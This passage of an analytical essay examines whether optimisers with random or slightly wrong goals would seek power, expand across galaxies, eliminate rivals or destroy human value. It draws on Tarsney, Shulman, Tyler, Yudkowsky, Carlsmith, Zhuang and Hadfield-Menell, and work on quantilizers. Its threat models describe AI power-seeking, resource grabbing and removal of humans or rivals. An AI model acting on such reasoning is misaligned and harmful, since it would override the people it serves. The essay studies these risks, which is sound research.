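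Survival roughly fits this pattern. A destroyed agent has only one lottery available, and it could usually have got the same lottery by surviving and doing nothing. Tarsney thinks that money, energy and computing power might also extend an agent's range of options in every direction, although he admits that this requires more idealised assumptions. An agent may accept some risk of a bad outcome to gain a more powerful position.

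However, a longer menu is not enough by itself. Suppose one option gives a 1/2 chance of outcome A, 1/3 of B and 1/6 of C. The other lets the agent choose between two lotteries, one giving A, B and C chances of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, and the other giving them chances of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Compared with the first option, both lotteries only move probability from A to B. An agent that prefers A takes the first option and an agent that prefers B takes the menu, so a random agent is equally likely to choose either.

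Some kinds of power can't be ranked without knowing more about the agent's goal. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes, and one position lets an agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. Another position lets it raise any one outcome to a 25% chance, with the other nine at about 8% each. An agent that only wants to avoid one disaster prefers the first position, because it can rule that disaster out. An agent that cares about only one outcome prefers the second, because its chance of success is 25% instead of 11%. Tarsney proves that, because of cases like this, no complete ranking of positions can predict what random agents will choose.

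But these difficulties shrink as an agent approaches absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected utility maximiser can do better than that, whatever it wants, and coming close is nearly as good. Tarsney expects most such agents to find near-absolute power attractive, unless their prospects are already very good or pursuing it would mean giving up a great deal. He thinks instrumental convergence may be a poor guide to how an AI would behave among rivals of similar strength. The claim about random goals concerns a single agent strong enough to get the outcome it prefers, the case where his argument is strongest.

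### Goals that keep an optimiser at home

Power over distant galaxies is useful to an agent only if it helps the agent get what it wants. Gallow gives the example of a Sia who wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Inventing new technology or hoarding resources would delay the delivery. If she wanted only to end her own life and could do it straight away, she would have no reason to do anything else.

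Impatience can also keep an agent at home, but it has to be extreme. If the agent in Turner and colleagues' model cares only about the next state, left and right are equally likely to be best, even though right leads to more options later. Suppose instead that rewards lose 1% of their weight each year and a probe takes 50 years to reach the next star. What it produces on arrival still has about 60% of its full weight, and a star provides vastly more energy than sending the probe used. The machines that arrive then face the same decision, so the optimiser could spread from star to star through the Milky Way. It would be unlikely to go much further, because the Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light years away, and over 2.5 million years the weight of a reward would fall to about 10⁻¹⁰⁹⁰⁰.

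Goals about one small place are harder to judge. An agent that wants a particular room to stay at 20 degrees for ever has no direct use for other stars, but asteroids, rivals and the death of the Sun all threaten the room. An expected utility maximiser will take any precaution that raises its chance of success, however slightly, if the precaution sacrifices nothing it cares about. The same applies to a goal that sounds easy, such as having at least one paperclip in existence. The agent could always make spares, guard them, and build more instruments to check that they are there. A small goal therefore doesn't guarantee a small effect. A deadline would help limit the effect, and so would a goal that counts the precautions as a loss.

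Under some goals, expansion is a loss. *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* mentions agents that would hate to be the direct cause of "space pollution". Reversing a goal adds only a few bits to its program, so a draw from short programs might produce about as many goals that dislike using matter as goals that like it. But an agent with a reversed goal often still has a reason to expand. An agent that wants as little helium as possible would have to visit the stars to get rid of it, and an agent that wants no paperclips might patrol the galaxy to stop anyone from making them. Only a dislike of something that expansion requires, such as probes, would reliably stop the agent from expanding.

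### Expanding first and using the matter later

*The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* holds that, other things equal, the civilisations that control the most territory will be those whose values most favour expansion. If this effect were strong, agents that wanted only to expand would claim galaxies before agents that wanted to do anything else with them. The main reason to think the effect may be weak comes from Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term future. In 2012 he compared two civilisations that begin colonising at about the same time: the Locusts, who want only to expand as fast as possible, and the Eudaimonians, who want to fill star systems with people who lead rich and happy lives.

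Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive as the Locusts, because they can expand at nearly full speed until they reach the most distant accessible galaxies and only then start creating happy lives. Their probes need extra instructions for what to do at the end, but any such probe already carries an enormous amount of software, star maps and technical knowledge. Shulman supposed that the instructions might add one part in a billion to the data. Since data make up only a small part of a probe, he estimated the loss of speed at perhaps one part in a trillion. After the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind, and random differences in the distances between stars would matter far more than that gap.

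In an endless universe, this tiny handicap would eventually let the faster probes surround the slower ones. But the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach, so the race ends within some billions of light years. Shulman also expected that error-correcting codes would stop the Eudaimonians' instructions from mutating. Both sides might burn a lot of matter to travel faster, but the Eudaimonians would stop once extra speed no longer gained them much.

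*The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* calls Shulman's argument "far from unassailable". The argument works best for agents that are patient and don't mind what colonisation involves. One reader of the essay imagined a civilisation that could complete its technology only by covering half its planets with computer chips, and that refused because it found this abhorrent. Rivals with fewer qualms would overrun it. An agent that discounts the future steeply would also do badly, because it would start using up matter long before the race to colonise was over.

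A random goal leads to expansion if its score keeps rising with the matter and energy devoted to it, or if more control keeps making success more certain, provided that discounting of later outcomes or penalties on the means don't outweigh the gain. Additive goals without a cap, such as making paperclips or calculating digits of pi, clearly meet this condition, and they are short enough that a draw from short programs should produce them often. Goals with early deadlines, goals that heavily discount the future, and goals that prescribe a fixed pattern of behaviour don't meet it. Nobody has proved what proportion of random goals lead to expansion, so the claim that most do is a reasonable judgement about which short goals are common.

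An optimiser that delivers its milk and stops can destroy less value than one that expands, because it leaves the galaxies for anyone who survives it. But if it kills everyone on Earth in the process and no other species ever arrives, as much value is lost as if the reachable universe had been turned into paperclips. When an optimiser does expand, its expansion reveals little about what it wants, since the Locusts and the Eudaimonians would look almost the same from outside for billions of years.

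## A machine civilisation built only as a means

An optimiser that expands has to build a great deal before it can do anything with distant galaxies. Even one whose only goal is to make paperclips needs mines, power stations, computers, self-repairing spacecraft and an accurate theory of physics. Tim Tyler, who writes about evolution and machine intelligence, raised this early and repeatedly as an objection to the claim about random goals. In long exchanges under Yudkowsky's essays, he argued that simple goals can lead to machine intelligence, nanotechnology and space travel, and that nobody had given a good reason to call such a future worthless.

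### Useful to almost anyone

Tyler argued that an agent serious about a long-term goal will take control of space and resources before it does much else. A paperclip maximiser that began by making paperclips would risk losing itself and its paperclips to aliens who had expanded first. He allowed exceptions for agents that heavily discount the future and for goals with built-in constraints, and he thought Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) described much the same tendency.

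He also drew on Richard Hollerith's "goal system zero", which consists of two activities that don't depend on what the goal is. One is making the process that carries out the goal more secure and robust, which Hollerith expected to involve vast computations and machines leaving Earth in all directions at a large fraction of the speed of light. The other is improving that process's model of reality, mainly through physics and cosmology.

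A blogger known as Roko went further in 2008. He proposed that we ought to adopt as final goals whatever a large majority of agents would do as a means, and called these "universal instrumental values". Tyler thought this "rather less sensible". His own claim was about what optimisers would do, and it doesn't require anyone to want resources or spacecraft for their own sake.

Yudkowsky attacked Roko's proposal in *Invisible Frameworks*, published on 22 August 2008. He wrote that almost any agent finds it useful to travel, so somebody who followed the proposal would drive around with no destination. Roko had suggested only attractive examples, such as creativity, and had no fixed procedure that would include creativity and exclude driving. A reader named Marcello gave a harsher example: destroying all agents with different aims would also help with most goals. Another reader replied that animals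 seldom wage war on their own species because they would lose too much. That is a fair point about rivals of similar strength, but a superintelligence might remove its rivals with little loss to itself.

Yudkowsky also asked why the fact that most agents would do something should move anyone. It would not move a paperclip maximiser. Roko eventually agreed that a liking for universal goals is a preference that one can reject, and he said he had never wanted to build such new ideas into an AI's goals.

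These objections don't affect Tyler's prediction. But a machine with Roko's final goals would keep adding to its abilities for as long as it could, whereas one whose final goal is paperclips would stop once further building no longer produced more paperclips or kept them safer. Tyler's rich universe would therefore last only as long as the building remained useful.

### Would an optimiser get bored?

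The most detailed argument about this concerns boredom. *In Praise of Boredom* describes human boredom as a wish for a steady trickle of new things to learn. Evolution may have given us this wish because it made our ancestors explore, but we now want novelty for its own sake. Yudkowsky warns against assuming that every rational agent will sometimes get bored and go exploring. His paperclip maximiser uses some of its resources to look for better methods and the rest to harvest matter and make paperclips by the best method it has found so far. As research brings smaller and smaller improvements, it does less research and makes more paperclips, in the same way, over and over.

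Tyler replied that Yudkowsky had picked an example in which the machine had already searched everywhere worth searching. An efficient optimiser in mostly unexplored territory will avoid returning to the same spot, and Tyler thought this is what boredom looks like from outside. He called boredom a universal instrumental value and thought human boredom was partly instrumental too. He noted that human boredom depends on the task, since people seldom tire of food or sex. He considered it a side issue whether the machine would *feel* bored.

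Another participant asked whether this was like saying that optimisers experience hunger if they need to eat. The comparison is a good one, because a machine low on fuel will look for fuel, but it will stop when the tank is full and won't develop an interest in cooking. In a later interview Yudkowsky accepted that very different agents would share a form of boredom, which he described as the best solution to the trade-off between exploring and using what one already knows. He said that it would lead to a "boring, worthless, valueless future". Tyler complained that Yudkowsky had asserted this without arguing for it.

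### How much exploring pays

The mathematics of exploration provides part of the missing argument. Suppose a machine has to choose between two methods a billion times. One works 90% of the time and the other 20%, but the machine doesn't know this at the start. Each attempt with the worse method wastes a chance to use the better one, but a machine that stops testing too soon may settle on the worse method for good.

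The statisticians Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins worked out in 1985 how much testing an efficient strategy needs in the long run. The number of attempts with the worse method grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds:

attempts ≈ ln(T) / D

Here T is the number of rounds, and D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how quickly results from the worse method show that it is worse. In this example D is about 1.36 and ln(10⁹) is about 20.7, which gives 15 attempts. Each attempt cuts the chance of mistaking the worse method for the better one to roughly a quarter of what it was. Over a billion rounds, the machine aims for a chance of about one in a billion, and 15 attempts bring it that low.

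So the machine uses the worse method in about 15 of the first billion rounds. Over a second billion, it will use that method only about 0.5 more times on average. Methods that are harder to tell apart need more testing. If one works 51% of the time and the other 50%, the machine will use the worse one about 100,000 times in the first billion rounds, which is still only one round in 10,000.

One of Yudkowsky's readers, a mathematician, objected that coast guards and fruit flies both search in a Lévy flight, a pattern of many short moves and a few very long ones, because it is mathematically optimal. But a coast guard searches this way because it doesn't know where the missing boat is, and it stops once it finds the boat. An efficient search can look varied and even inventive without continuing forever.

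### Problems without a fixed list of answers

The calculation assumes that the machine has a complete list of methods from the start, but engineers don't have one. A device with 100 parts, each of which could be any of ten kinds, has 10¹⁰⁰ possible designs, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Nobody could test them all, and every invention makes new designs possible. This supports Tyler's view, because an optimiser with a hard enough problem might keep exploring new designs for a very long time. He added that learning to expand through a galaxy would be slow, because some experiments would have to be on the scale of the galaxy.

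But a machine doesn't need to test designs one by one. A good theory rules out whole classes of designs at once, as the conservation of energy rules out every perpetual motion machine. Physics may also limit how much any discovery can help. If the optimiser already turns 99.9% of its matter into paperclips, a perfect method would increase its output by only about 0.1%, so it should never use more than about a thousandth of its matter to look for one.

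With billions of galaxies in reach, a thousandth of the reachable universe could still mean millions of galaxies full of laboratories. The figure would probably be far lower, because one laboratory can make a discovery and send it to all the others, and because the later discoveries would be worth less than the full 0.1%. The limit also applies only to goals like paperclips, where there is a finite amount of matter to convert.

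Some goals have no such ceiling. There are infinitely many theorems, so an optimiser with the goal of proving new ones would never run out. If every theorem counted equally, though, it could prove that 1 + 1 = 2, 1 + 2 = 3, and so on for ever. To keep it doing anything a mathematician would recognise as research, the goal would have to reward difficulty or depth, which are hard to define briefly. Tyler's argument therefore works best for a fairly special class of goals, in which new problems keep appearing and the optimiser can't score well by solving only easy ones.

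### How long the building would last

Nobody knows how long the building phase of such a civilisation would last. If settling and converting every reachable galaxy took 20 billion years, that would be 0.2% of the roughly 10 trillion years for which the smallest stars burn. Finished objects could last much longer than stars. If paperclips survived for 10³⁰ years, the building phase would take up about 2 × 10⁻²⁰ of that time.

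Counting years may be unfair to Tyler, since most of the activity would happen while the paperclips were being made, and very little afterwards. Energy would be plentiful during that time, because ordinary matter is mostly hydrogen, and fusing hydrogen into iron for paperclips releases nearly 1% of its mass as energy. The optimiser could use that energy to run laboratories for a very long time, but it would have no reason to once the results stopped helping.

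For a goal such as calculating digits of pi, most of the activity happens in the final state. Any energy the optimiser uses for building is energy it can't use for calculating, so it will use as little as it can in the building phase.

Some machinery would probably stay in use permanently, because paperclips need protection from collisions and decay. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* argues that digital error correction could keep a set of values intact for millions or even billions of years, and that copies in many places would protect it from any local accident. This is a reason to doubt that the machinery would drift away from its original goal and start doing something more interesting, even over billions of years.

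### Would it keep a museum?

Tyler thought that an instrumental civilisation might also preserve some things people already care about. An agent that wants to predict the future needs records of the past, and knowing how its makers evolved could help it predict what aliens might be like. He therefore expected even some paperclip maximisers to keep museums. He imagined something like a dinosaur theme park, and thought a few humans might survive as exhibits. They would not need much space, since present-day museums already give some dinosaurs far more room than a living person needs.

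His critics replied that a museum is a wasteful way to store data. A scan of a few human bodies and a copy of the world's libraries might give the machine almost all the information it could use. Tyler could point out that keeping humans alive would take almost none of a galaxy's resources, but an optimiser would still compare that use of matter with the next best one. It would keep a person alive only if it valued that more than a record of the person plus whatever else it could make from the same matter. So Tyler has a decent argument that the machine would keep records of humanity, but not that it would keep people alive.

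### Whether the machinery is worth anything

Tyler's prediction about the machinery, even if correct, doesn't settle whether the machinery has any value. He based his more optimistic judgement on a comparison with life on Earth. In 1995 the biologist Richard Dawkins asked what an engineer who had designed living things would have been trying to maximise, and answered that it was the survival of DNA. In *God's Utility Function*, Tyler answers that it was entropy production, which here means turning usable energy into waste heat as fast as possible. A rainforest does this with sunlight, and he expects fusion reactors to do it faster. He remarked elsewhere that entropy hardly seems more interesting than paperclips. Yet life on Earth is full of interesting things, so maximising something dull can still produce an interesting world.

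One critic replied that this confuses a goal with a side effect, and that Tyler might as well say that cows act to maximise methane in the atmosphere. Scientists also dispute whether living things maximise entropy production. Even if they do, the comparison has a serious weakness, because natural selection can't look ahead. It doesn't eliminate songbirds just because something else would produce heat more efficiently, and it has produced animals that want food, company and play for their own sake. A superintelligent optimiser can look ahead, and it has good reason not to build helpers that would develop wants of their own.

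Suppose the civilisation consists only of machinery, with nobody to enjoy it. (Whether the machines might be conscious is a separate question.) In 1903 the philosopher G. E. Moore asked readers to imagine two worlds that no one would ever see, one extremely beautiful and the other a heap of filth. He thought it would be better for the beautiful one to exist. Someone who agrees could find some value in a fleet of elegant probes or a correct theory of physics. Moore later changed his mind and held that nothing is good in itself unless it contains some feeling.

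His earlier view doesn't help Tyler much either. The optimiser designs its probes for speed and reliability, so any beauty is accidental. If a complete theory of physics is valuable in itself, one copy may hold most of that value, and millions of galaxies of machinery would add little. The building phase would then be better than an empty universe but worth only a tiny fraction of what the same resources could have produced. To value it more, one would have to think complicated, purposeful activity is good in itself, whatever its purpose. Some of Tyler's readers didn't think so. One argued that people want a complex future because they want many different things at once, and that big machines are much less interesting than what people do.

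### Many optimisers in competition

The discussion so far has assumed a single optimiser. With many, the building phase might never end, because each would have to keep improving to survive the others. One critic likewise argued that Yudkowsky's argument about boredom applies fully only if a single AI takes over quickly. Among competitors, an agent content to repeat its best method might lose to one that kept exploring.

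Tyler put his main hope in evolution more broadly. He said it had produced all the value in the present and would produce the value in the future. His idea of evolution included cooperation between species and the appearance of new variants as well as competition, and he expected new variants to become more interesting once intelligent beings were designing them.

The economist Robin Hanson has long argued that advanced AI is more likely to arrive as many systems spread through an economy than as one system that overtakes everybody. He also argues that people who share a world with capable machines should care more about good laws than about whether the machines have human values. Laws against theft and violence allow agents with very different goals to trade, which could matter a great deal to humans who are still alive and own something. But if all the agents are optimisers with random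 goals, these laws only protect each one's right to fill its own territory with its own product.

Competition may not last, either. Fighting and racing use up resources, so optimisers that could make binding agreements would do better to divide the universe between them and stop competing. The evolution Tyler describes also needs new variants, which each optimiser could prevent with the error correction Forethought describes.

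Merely having more optimisers gains little. Suppose that each has a one-in-a-million chance of a good goal. With a single optimiser, there is a one-in-a-million chance that the whole universe goes well. With a million optimisers that hold equal shares, there is about a 63% chance that at least one has a good goal, but each controls only a millionth of the universe. On average, a millionth of the universe goes to good goals in both cases. Dividing the universe makes it much more likely that there is some value, but much less likely that there is a great deal. This would be a real improvement on easygoing theories of value, where a small territory could hold most of what matters. But if a good goal takes 100 bits to specify, no realistic number of optimisers would help.

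Carlsmith reaches a similar doubt by imagining a universe shared between maximisers of paperclips, staples and thumb-tacks. If all office supplies are worthless, a mixture of them is no better than paperclips alone. Yet he notes that many people expect a balance of power to preserve value, even if nobody involved shares their values. He considers whether this might be because rivals would keep each optimiser from pushing its goal to extremes, but he can't think of a convincing example. He also points out that any agent, with or without rivals, gets as much as it can from the options it has.

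He finds more promise in the idea that agents who constantly deal with each other might create something healthier than a set of separate territories, much as an ecosystem is more than a list of its species. He thinks this deserves more study, but he doesn't see why the result should be better by the standards of someone whose values none of the agents share. An ecosystem of random optimisers could have markets, treaties, spies and engineers, but each would exist only because it helped an optimiser make paperclips or staples, and would be replaced as soon as that optimiser found something more efficient.

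## Human values with one part left out

A goal drawn at random has almost nothing in common with what people want. Someone trying to build a machine with good values would probably get much closer, so we should also consider a machine whose values match human ones in every respect but one. Yudkowsky argues in *Value is Fragile* that one missing part can ruin the future, and he gives three examples.

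The first mind has every human value except boredom. It finds one superb experience and replays it until the end of time, throughout all the space it can reach. The second mind wants all the feelings that people enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real. It feels that it has made an important discovery, found the perfect lover and helped a friend, but it has done none of these things. The third mind cares about everything except experience itself, so it makes real discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy.

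Yudkowsky thinks that each of these omissions would leave the future with no value. The first mind never moves on to anything new. The second wrongly believes that its experiences are wonderfully novel, and he calls its future boring and repetitive too. He writes that the third mind's universe, with no one to witness it, "might as well not be", though he admits that he doesn't know whether such a mind is possible. He doesn't claim that every omission would make the future worthless, and a mind that lacked only our taste for salty food would presumably still produce a splendid one.

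Not everyone shares Yudkowsky's verdicts. Carlsmith says that some of his friends would accept endless repetition of the best experiences, or life in a machine that supplies convincing illusions. A hedonist might think the endless repetition is the best possible future. And if pleasure has any value, a universe full of bliss is better than an empty one, unless bliss is worthless without variety. Yudkowsky's conclusion therefore holds only if nothing else has value without variety and contact with reality. If they are just two good things among others, a future that lacks one of them loses less value.

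### What the optimiser does with the missing part

An optimiser can get rid of something just because its goal leaves that thing out. Suppose it has 100 units of resources to divide between two things, a and b, and its goal counts only a. Any unit spent on b would score more if spent on a, so the optimiser spends all 100 units on a and none on b.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general version of this. In its model, the world is a list of attributes, and the human is better off whenever any attribute rises. All the attributes draw on limited resources, so raising one eventually means lowering another. The human gives a robot a goal that includes only some of the attributes, and the robot raises its score as far as it can. The paper's first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the goal will be at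 its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the goal, and get a better score.

This theorem doesn't say how much the human loses. As Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out, the final state may not even be a bad one. The loss depends on how the parts of value combine, as the example with 100 units shows:

| True value | Best possible result | Result when the goal counts only a | Share kept |
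|---|---|---|---|
| √(a × b) | 50 | 0 | 0% |
| √a + √b | 14.1 | 10 | 71% |
| a + b | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| a + 1,000b | 100,000 | 100 | 0.1% |

In the first two rows, the best plan is to spend 50 units on each part. In the first row the parts multiply, so a is worth nothing without b, and leaving b out leaves no value. In the second row they add, so the optimiser still produces plenty of a, and 71% of the value survives. If there were 100 parts that added in this way, a goal that omitted one would lose only about 0.5% of the value.

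Consciousness is the best candidate for a part that multiplies the value of the others, because joy and love seem impossible if nobody feels anything. Boredom is a more doubtful candidate, because somebody could think that the thousandth replay of a perfect day adds a little less than the first. Repetition would then waste resources without making the original day worthless.

But omitting a value is not always safe even when values add together, as the last row shows. There, b is a thousand times better than a as a use of resources, so an optimiser whose goal omits b would use all its resources on a and lose nearly all the value it could have produced.

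### Leaving something out and getting it slightly wrong

Carlsmith also quotes a broader claim from Yudkowsky, that as an exact 1,000-byte description of worthwhile happiness is changed at random, the value of what an AI produces from it will fall off rapidly. Yudkowsky's three examples don't establish this. Carlsmith credits the researcher Katja Grace with observing that they are all quite specific ways of being slightly different from human values.

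How much value is lost depends on the kind of error. Suppose the true value of dividing the 100 units is √(a × b), and the optimiser's utility function includes both a and b but gives too much weight to a, so it spends 60 units on a and 40 on b. The result is worth 49 out of a possible 50. A split of 90 to 10 is still worth 30, or 60% of the best. The value falls to about 20% of the best only when the split reaches 99 to 1.

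So a goal can give something the wrong weight and still lead to quite good results, but a mistake about what the thing is can be much worse. If the optimiser gives b exactly the right weight but counts shop-window mannequins as people, it will use 50 units on mannequins and the human will get no b. Changing a few bytes of a description could produce either kind of mistake. Whether value "falls off rapidly" depends on how often such changes produce the second kind, which nobody has measured.

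### When things can get worse than nothing

In the example, b can't fall below zero, but some of the things people care about can. A person's welfare, for instance, can sink from happiness through indifference into misery. Suppose that a is still worth √a, that each unit of misery counts as minus one, and that the optimiser gains one extra unit of a for every unit of misery it causes. If it causes 300 units of misery, it gets 400 units of a, which are worth 20, so the total is −280. This is far worse than an empty universe, even though the parts of value are only added together, and more misery would make it worse still.

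Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives the exact conditions under which the loss has no limit. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Under these conditions, it makes no difference which optimisation method the robot uses or which attributes the human mentioned. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the first condition can hold when total value is the sum of the value from each attribute, provided that each attribute adds less value, relative to the resources it requires, as there is more of it.

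They illustrate this with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community, but the system's goal includes only two of these. Whichever two it includes, the true total rises at first, levels off, and then drops below where it started. The early gains are real, so somebody who watched only the beginning could easily conclude that the goal was good enough.

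The model's main weakness is its assumption that all the attributes compete for resources. If healthy workers produce more paperclips, making them ill frees no resources, and an optimiser that cares only about paperclips will look after their health. Much of ordinary economic life depends on such incentives. They would give little protection against a superintelligence that could replace the workers with machines, though it might also have no use for the workers' misery. The theorem shows that an omitted attribute will end up at its minimum if lowering it always frees something useful, but not that causing suffering would be useful to an optimiser with the resources of many galaxies.

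### Whether other people are paperclip maximisers too

The argument about extreme optimisation is not specific to machines, and people's values also differ. In the essay *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith asks whether the same reasoning makes most humans paperclip maximisers relative to each other.

Classical utilitarians want to maximise happiness minus suffering, while negative utilitarians want only to reduce suffering. The two groups may read the same blogs and think in much the same style, but classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss and negative utilitarians would prefer it empty. Carlsmith wonders whether even classical utilitarians might disagree about exactly which pleasure is best, with each group regarding the others' universes as nearly worthless.

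He also quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to train lines that share a track through a city and then run in opposite directions. Most moral systems agree that stealing from the poor is wrong and giving to charity is good, because people developed them to fit the same familiar cases. In Alexander's example, one system taken to its extreme recommends a universe of drugged rats, and another an eternity of hymns inside giant cubes of semi-precious stone. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a similar split between theories of welfare in *No Easy Eutopia*. Money, health and education help people today whether welfare is pleasure, getting what one wants, or things like friendship and knowledge. A civilisation that could design new minds could supply any one of these three kinds of welfare without the others.

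A person's own values may change after they read a book or fall in love, so someone who took fragility seriously enough would trust no one with the future except their present self. Carlsmith presents this as where the premises lead if nothing else intervenes, but he doesn't hold the view himself. He thinks a great many people would produce something far better than paperclips.

The fragility of value doesn't by itself imply that a future shaped by other people would be poor by one's own values. It implies only that, given two fixed sets of values, intensely optimising the future for one will produce a poor result by the other. People who start with very different values might still come to share the same ones after long reflection. They might also continue to disagree but like each other's futures well enough, if they differed only in how much weight they gave to things. And if nobody ever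 has the power to optimise a whole universe, nobody will have to live in someone else's ideal one.

People who resist the conclusion have an answer to each of these points. One is that people's values would converge if they reflected on them, which Carlsmith considers a convenient hypothesis that still needs a defence. Another is that many human desires can be fully satisfied. A tiny part of the universe might give people the comfort and status they want for themselves and their families, leaving the rest for aims that more people share. Carlsmith asks why, if this works for people, nobody could build a machine whose desires can be fully satisfied too.

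He finds the answer about power most instructive. People live together by relying on laws, checks and balances, and the fact that no one is strong enough to ignore everybody else. They have never done so by sharing a single utility function. He therefore suggests that the problem of AI may be less about values, and more about the balance of power, than it first appears. This offers limited comfort, because AI might destroy that balance, and good values would still need enough power behind them to be protected.

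One of Carlsmith's readers objected to the idea that each new agent with different values makes the world worse for those already in it. If that were true, ordinary population growth would be bad for everyone alive. The reader doubted that he would be better off on an Earth of 800 million people than on one of 8 billion, even though he would have ten times the share of power. This is a good objection to fearing every difference in values, but not to fearing a single optimiser that controls everything, since other people are good for the reader mainly because they trade with him, invent things he can use and can't simply take what he has.

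The human case may be less alarming than the general argument implies. People probably differ more in how they weigh things than in which things they care about at all, and in the example with 100 units, getting the weights wrong loses little value. The two kinds of utilitarian are an exception, because one of them leaves out happiness completely.

### How rare the best futures are

Even a future that everyone in it approves of could miss most of what was possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill test this in *No Easy Eutopia* by imagining a "common-sense utopia". In it, a hundred billion people at a time live happily, freely and at peace, on Earth or, if they choose, beyond it. Science advances, nature is restored, and there is very little suffering among animals or digital minds. They ask whether such a future would be "mostly great", meaning at least half as valuable as the best feasible one.

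A future civilisation could fall short in ways its inhabitants never noticed. It might be too small, since a flourishing galaxy could hold billions of times as much value as a flourishing solar system. It might treat digital minds as property, or give them so many votes that they controlled a society in which human values mattered more. On some theories of population it should contain far more people, each somewhat less happy, and on others that would be a terrible mistake. Often no choice is acceptable on every reasonable theory.

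Moorhouse and MacAskill model the effect of leaving out one part by treating value as a product of separate factors. Forethought, which published the essay, gives an example with six scores between 0 and 1. Five are 0.87 or higher and the other is 0.03. Their average is 0.78, but their product is only 0.021.

They then draw each score at random, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. With five factors, the average future is worth about 0.03, and a future better than three quarters of the others is worth only 0.034. They treat a future at the 99.9th percentile, worth about 0.48, as the best feasible in this model. The chance of getting at least half of that value is about 1.6%.

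That figure depends on the factors being independent, and they probably aren't. A society wise enough to treat digital minds well may also be more likely to get population ethics right. If all five factors rose and fell together, the chance of a mostly great future would be about 13%, which is still low but eight times the original figure. The model also assumes that any factor can fall almost to zero, and that this would remove almost all of the future's value. The same assumption is why the omissions in Yudkowsky's examples are so destructive.

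### Theories that are hard to please

Moorhouse and MacAskill also argue that most theories of value are fussy even without multiplying factors. They begin with theories on which value grows in proportion to resources, without limit. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the value of the best feasible future. To be mostly great, a future must also put its resources to nearly the best possible use. As with an additive goal, the best outcome repeats the most efficient arrangement of matter everywhere. If most other arrangements yield less than half as much value, as Moorhouse and MacAskill expect, almost any other plan falls short.

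They support that expectation partly with reports of extreme experiences. Dostoevsky said that a few seconds of the bliss that came with his epilepsy were worth ten years of life. They suspect exaggeration, but also cite a survey in which more than half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. Minds very unlike ours might be capable of much more intense experiences than we are.

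Suppose that the mind without boredom in Yudkowsky's first example fills every reachable galaxy with an experience one thousandth as good, per unit of matter, as the best possible use. On these theories, it achieves 0.1% of the best feasible value, which is still 20 million times more than the ideal society that stayed in the Milky Way. Anyone who calls its future worthless because it falls so far short of the best would have to say the same of a galaxy full of flourishing people. To rank the Milky Way society higher, one has to hold that repetition destroys value, or that value stops growing in proportion to size.

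The second option leads to bounded theories, on which value approaches a ceiling. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that few of these theories offer an easy way out, although it might seem that a modest civilisation could get most of the way to the ceiling. If the ceiling applies to the whole universe, which is enormous and probably contains many other civilisations, humanity can change the total only slightly. Over such a small range the curve towards the ceiling is almost a straight line, so value again grows nearly in proportion to resources.

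The ceiling could instead apply only to the difference that humanity makes. Then it matters whether good and bad things have separate ceilings. Suppose that x star systems of good things are worth x/(x + 1), and x star systems of bad things are worth −x/(x + 1). If a civilisation has 10²² star systems of good things and one of bad things, the good things score almost exactly 1 and the bad things score −1/2, so the total is about 1/2. Bad things can therefore remove half the value even when they make up only one part in 10²² of the civilisation, so a theory like this is extremely hard to satisfy.

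A future can count as mostly great much more easily under a theory that subtracts the bad from the good before applying the ceiling. In the same example, the single bad star system would make no noticeable difference. But suppose a million galaxies of misery exactly cancel a million galaxies of happiness. Adding one common-sense utopia around a single star could then turn a future no better than extinction into a mostly great one. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this hard to believe. They add that if there is no limit on how bad things can get, these theories may imply that human extinction is preferable, because a small chance of a terrible future could outweigh a large chance of a wonderful one.

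If someone is unsure which theory is right and averages them, the result depends on how they put the theories on a common scale. One method gives every theory the same gap in value between extinction and the best feasible future. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that when astronomers discovered in the early twentieth century that the universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought, this method would have cut the weight of unbounded theories to less than a billionth. They consider this absurd. They prefer methods that give unbounded theories more influence, which makes the average fussy too.

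"No Easy Eutopia" concludes that an easygoing theory is unlikely to be correct. Its arguments are strong, but they concern only the share of the best possible value that is achieved, and a universe with a small share need not be bleak.

### Desires that fill up and optimisers that stop

A ceiling could also apply to the optimiser's own goal, with very different effects. Suppose the machine wants only ten units of a and cares about b a millionth as much. It would then put ten units into a and the other 90 into b, instead of putting everything into a as it would without the limit. If true value is √(a × b), the result is worth 30, or 60% of the best possible. This works only if the machine cares about b at all. Otherwise it may use the other 90 units to protect its ten units of a, for the same reason that an agent content with a single paperclip would keep making spares.

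Another possibility is an optimiser that stops short of the maximum. If true value is √(a × b) and the goal counts only a, moving from 90 units of a to 99 improves the score by a tenth but destroys two thirds of the remaining value. Stopping at 90 would do far less harm, provided that the optimiser left the last ten units in b. One design of this kind, the quantilizer, takes a range of plans that a person might propose and picks at random from, say, the top 1% by its own score, instead of searching for the best plan. Its expected harm is then at most 100 times that of picking at random from the whole range. This guarantee is useful where ordinary human plans are very safe, but less so for settling distant galaxies, where nobody has a record of safe plans to start from.

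If the goal is right, the quantilizer's restraint would make it miss most of the improvements that fully optimising that goal would bring. The same restraint would avoid the disasters that come from optimising a faulty goal, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how likely the goal is to be faulty.

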